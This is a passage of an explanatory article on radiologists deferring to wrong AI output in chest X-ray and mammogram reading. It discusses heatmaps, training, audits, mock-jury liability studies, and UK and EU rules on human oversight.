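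Doctors who saw boxes also decided faster whether to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. They had already looked at each X-ray before the advice appeared, but this evidently didn't stop it from influencing them. The published figures don't include accuracy without AI, so we can't tell how many of the wrong answers the advice caused. Some of these X-rays may have been difficult for anyone to read.

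A convincing explanation may not help the radiologist decide what a suspicious spot is. A box shows only where the software found the spot, and a box around a nipple looks just as precise as one around a tumour. Explanations help even less when the software wrongly reports an image as normal, because it has no suspicious spot to show, and a blank heatmap at best repeats the error.

In a study by Pesapane and colleagues, radiologists followed wrong AI output about half as often when they saw heatmaps alongside the AI's category for each mammogram. With heatmaps, they followed wrong output in 17.8% of readings when the AI output came first and 17.2% when it came second.

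Two features of the study's design weaken this result. The session with heatmaps was always the last of three, so the radiologists had already read the same 200 mammograms twice. The researchers also created the errors by shifting the AI's recommendation by one category. If they left the heatmap unchanged, it would have reflected the original, better recommendation, and the radiologists could have spotted the error from the mismatch. When real software makes a mistake, the heatmap comes from the same faulty calculation as the answer.

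Pesapane seems to share some of these doubts. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* (AuntMinnieEurope), he advises trainees to treat a heatmap as a reason to look again, never as reassurance, because it can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

### Training and warnings

Pesapane's team also recommends teaching radiologists the common ways AI fails and discussing cases where radiologists and software disagreed. In her editorial on the Nottingham study, Paola Clauser asked for particular care with trainees. Both proposals are sensible, but neither study tested whether such training makes readers defer less to wrong output.

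Such teaching could help because radiologists rarely encounter these errors in practice. In a department with 10,000 X-rays a year from GPs, software like that in LungIMPACT would call about six cancers normal. If a dozen radiologists shared the reading, each would see one such case every two years on average, and might never learn of the error. A teaching collection could show them 30 in an afternoon. It could also make them think the software is often wrong, so the teacher would have to explain how rare these cases are.

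Evidence on whether warnings about error rates help is limited and discouraging. In the Jichi eye-tracking experiment, all three radiologists knew the simulated AI's sensitivity and specificity, but one still withdrew most of the correct findings that the AI had missed. The warning may have helped the other two, but the experiment had no unwarned group for comparison.

A general warning that AI makes mistakes could do more harm than good, because readers would also discount its correct advice. Suppose software is right on 90% of images, and readers respond to it as they did in the study that recorded their answers before and after the feedback. A warning that halved their response to all AI output would raise their accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points on the images where the software is wrong and lower it by 6 points on the others.

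Warnings should work better if they specify which kinds of cancer the software tends to miss. Overall sensitivity is little help in judging a faint patch near the collarbone. A radiologist who knew that the software leaves, say, 40% of such cancers unmarked would have reason to give less weight to a missing mark. A single hospital is unlikely to have enough confirmed cancers of each kind to calculate these rates, so the manufacturer or several hospitals together would have to supply them.

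### Reviewing disagreements and tracing cancers back

Many hospitals could copy the safety review in LungIMPACT, in which experts checked most of the X-rays where the software and the report disagreed. Such a review can find correct warnings that a reader dismissed, but it can't find a cancer on an X-ray that both the reader and the AI called normal. Harmful deference to a wrong "normal" always ends in such agreement. If a reader decides not to report a nodule because the software didn't mark it, there is no disagreement left to review.

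The review may therefore look better as radiologists defer more. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), a study of radiologists who used AI on CT scans for blood clots in the lungs, disagreement between the radiologists and the software fell sharply in the two years after the software was introduced. This may be because the radiologists learned when to trust the software, or because they stopped contradicting it.

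Departments also need to work back from the patients who turn out to have lung cancer. The Royal College's audit method, in which staff collect each patient's chest X-rays from the 12 months before diagnosis, would work well with two additions. First, the hospital would have to keep the AI output exactly as the reader saw it, along with the software version. Second, someone who doesn't know the diagnosis should reread the old images, mixed with images from healthy people, to establish which tumours a reader could reasonably have found.

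Even this can't separate deference from an ordinary miss unless the hospital knows what the reader thought before seeing the AI output. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review about a different organ, recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI result and the final decision, then counting changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right. For this reason alone, it would be worth having radiologists read a sample of X-rays before they see the AI output, even if doing so doesn't protect them much. Pesapane suggests a simpler version, in which radiologists write one line whenever they overrule the AI or change their reading because of it. That relies on them noticing that the AI has changed their mind.

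A single hospital would learn slowly from such an audit. At the rate in LungIMPACT, a department with 10,000 X-rays a year from GPs would find three or four patients a year with cancer whose X-rays both the software and the reader had called normal, including some whose tumours nobody could have seen. The results would also be delayed, because half of the patients in that group took about six months or more to get a diagnosis. A faster check is to run the software on a fixed set of known cancers after each update. Clauser recommends regular local audits of the AI's performance, especially after updates, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). Testing on known cancers would detect a change in the software but would not show how readers respond to it.

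### What would a jury think?

Radiologists also have to consider how a missed cancer would look in court. In a study published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025, Michael Bernstein, who led the Brown reader experiment, and his colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to judge two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in the brain, and in the other an abnormality in the chest, and both patients had come to harm, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). The researchers varied what participants learned about the AI.

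The table gives the results for the brain case, then those from a second experiment with 282 people, reported in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*. The last column shows which behaviour each result would encourage.

| What the mock jurors learned | Sided with the patient | Behaviour it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist had no AI | 56% | (comparison) |
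| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% | Agreeing with a "normal" |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors knew how often its negative results are wrong | about 33% | Agreeing with a "normal", and keeping error rates ready for court |
| The AI found the bleed | almost 75% | Acting on every warning |
| Second experiment: the AI found it, and the radiologist read the scan once, with AI | 74.7% | Acting on every warning |
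| Second experiment: the AI found it, and the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the AI output | 52.9% | Recording one's own reading first |

Radiologists face the heaviest penalty for dismissing a correct warning. They could avoid it by recommending a CT scan for every mark, but at the hypothetical product's low threshold, that would mean scanning 2,000 of every 10,000 healthy people. Two radiologists in the brain aneurysm study felt pressure not to dismiss marks. Fear of liability may therefore reduce wrong dismissals by making radiologists defer to more false alarms.

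Radiologists get no extra blame for missing a cancer that the AI also missed. The drop from 56% to 50% could be due to chance, but either way it gives them no legal reason to search harder when the software has found nothing, beyond the ordinary one that a cancer they find doesn't lead to a lawsuit.

Bernstein argues that error rates make people more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict the AI, because many people assume it is always right. However, the fall from 50% to about 33% comes from the version in which the radiologist and the AI agreed. Those jurors heard the AI's false omission rate, the share of its negative results that are wrong. Like the negative predictive value, this rate looks reassuring even for poor software when disease is rare, and it doesn't show whether a competent radiologist should have seen this bleed. Jurors may have excused the radiologist for trusting a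 machine that is usually right, and the same reasoning leads to much harmful deference.

The second experiment gives radiologists a legal reason to read the image before seeing the AI's result, but only for cases where the AI's warning is correct and they reject it. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether an earlier unaided reading would reduce the blame when the AI also missed the finding. It could increase the blame, because a radiologist who wrote "possible nodule" and deleted it after the AI reported "normal" would have left a record of having been right at first. The prospect of explaining that in court might make radiologists slower to withdraw a suspicion, or less willing to write one down.

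These results come from people who read short descriptions, without hearing lawyers or expert witnesses or deliberating with other jurors. They may also apply mainly to countries like the United States. In England, for example, a judge normally decides negligence claims without a jury. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that the earlier American experiments don't show what happens in legal systems that rely on court-appointed experts.

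### What do the rules require of readers?

In the UK, the radiation regulations require a human to sign off each X-ray report, but a signature doesn't prove that the person judged the image independently. NICE's 2023 guidance on chest X-ray software was more cautious than many hospitals have been. It called for more research before the NHS adopted the software for GPs' patients, and allowed hospitals already using it to continue only if a clinician also reviewed the images and the hospital evaluated the results. NICE wanted evidence comparing clinicians using the software with clinicians working alone, so the research it called for would test how readers respond to the software. But it let hospitals choose the reading order and set no limit on how often readers may follow a wrong result.

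The European Union's AI Act classifies most AI in medical devices as high-risk and requires human oversight of it (Elnaeem, 2026, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*). Article 14 names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Manufacturers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of this tendency and can disregard or override the output. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties will not apply to medical devices before August 2027.

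The Act therefore covers reader behaviour, but mostly as something to be aware of. A manufacturer could probably comply by adding a paragraph to the manual and a button for rejecting the output. The Act requires a declared level of accuracy for the software but no equivalent figure for its users, such as how many cancers they miss when it wrongly shows "normal".

The five professional societies represented by Brady and colleagues have similar priorities. They want hospitals to test software on their own patients before using it, then monitor its accuracy for drift. They also want radiologists to learn the software's limits and risks, and they warn against complicated screens. Elnaeem gives ultrasound staff more detailed advice for daily work, asking them to check every AI output, record how AI contributed to each examination, and carry out audits afterwards. This is one author's proposal,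 which hospitals don't have to follow.

HSSIB, England's patient-safety body, also concentrated on the software in its recommendation on testing AI products. In a January 2022 reply, the recipient accepted the task, estimated that it would take six to nine months, and asked for about £50,000. Neither the recommendation nor the reply mentions testing the radiologists who would use the algorithms.
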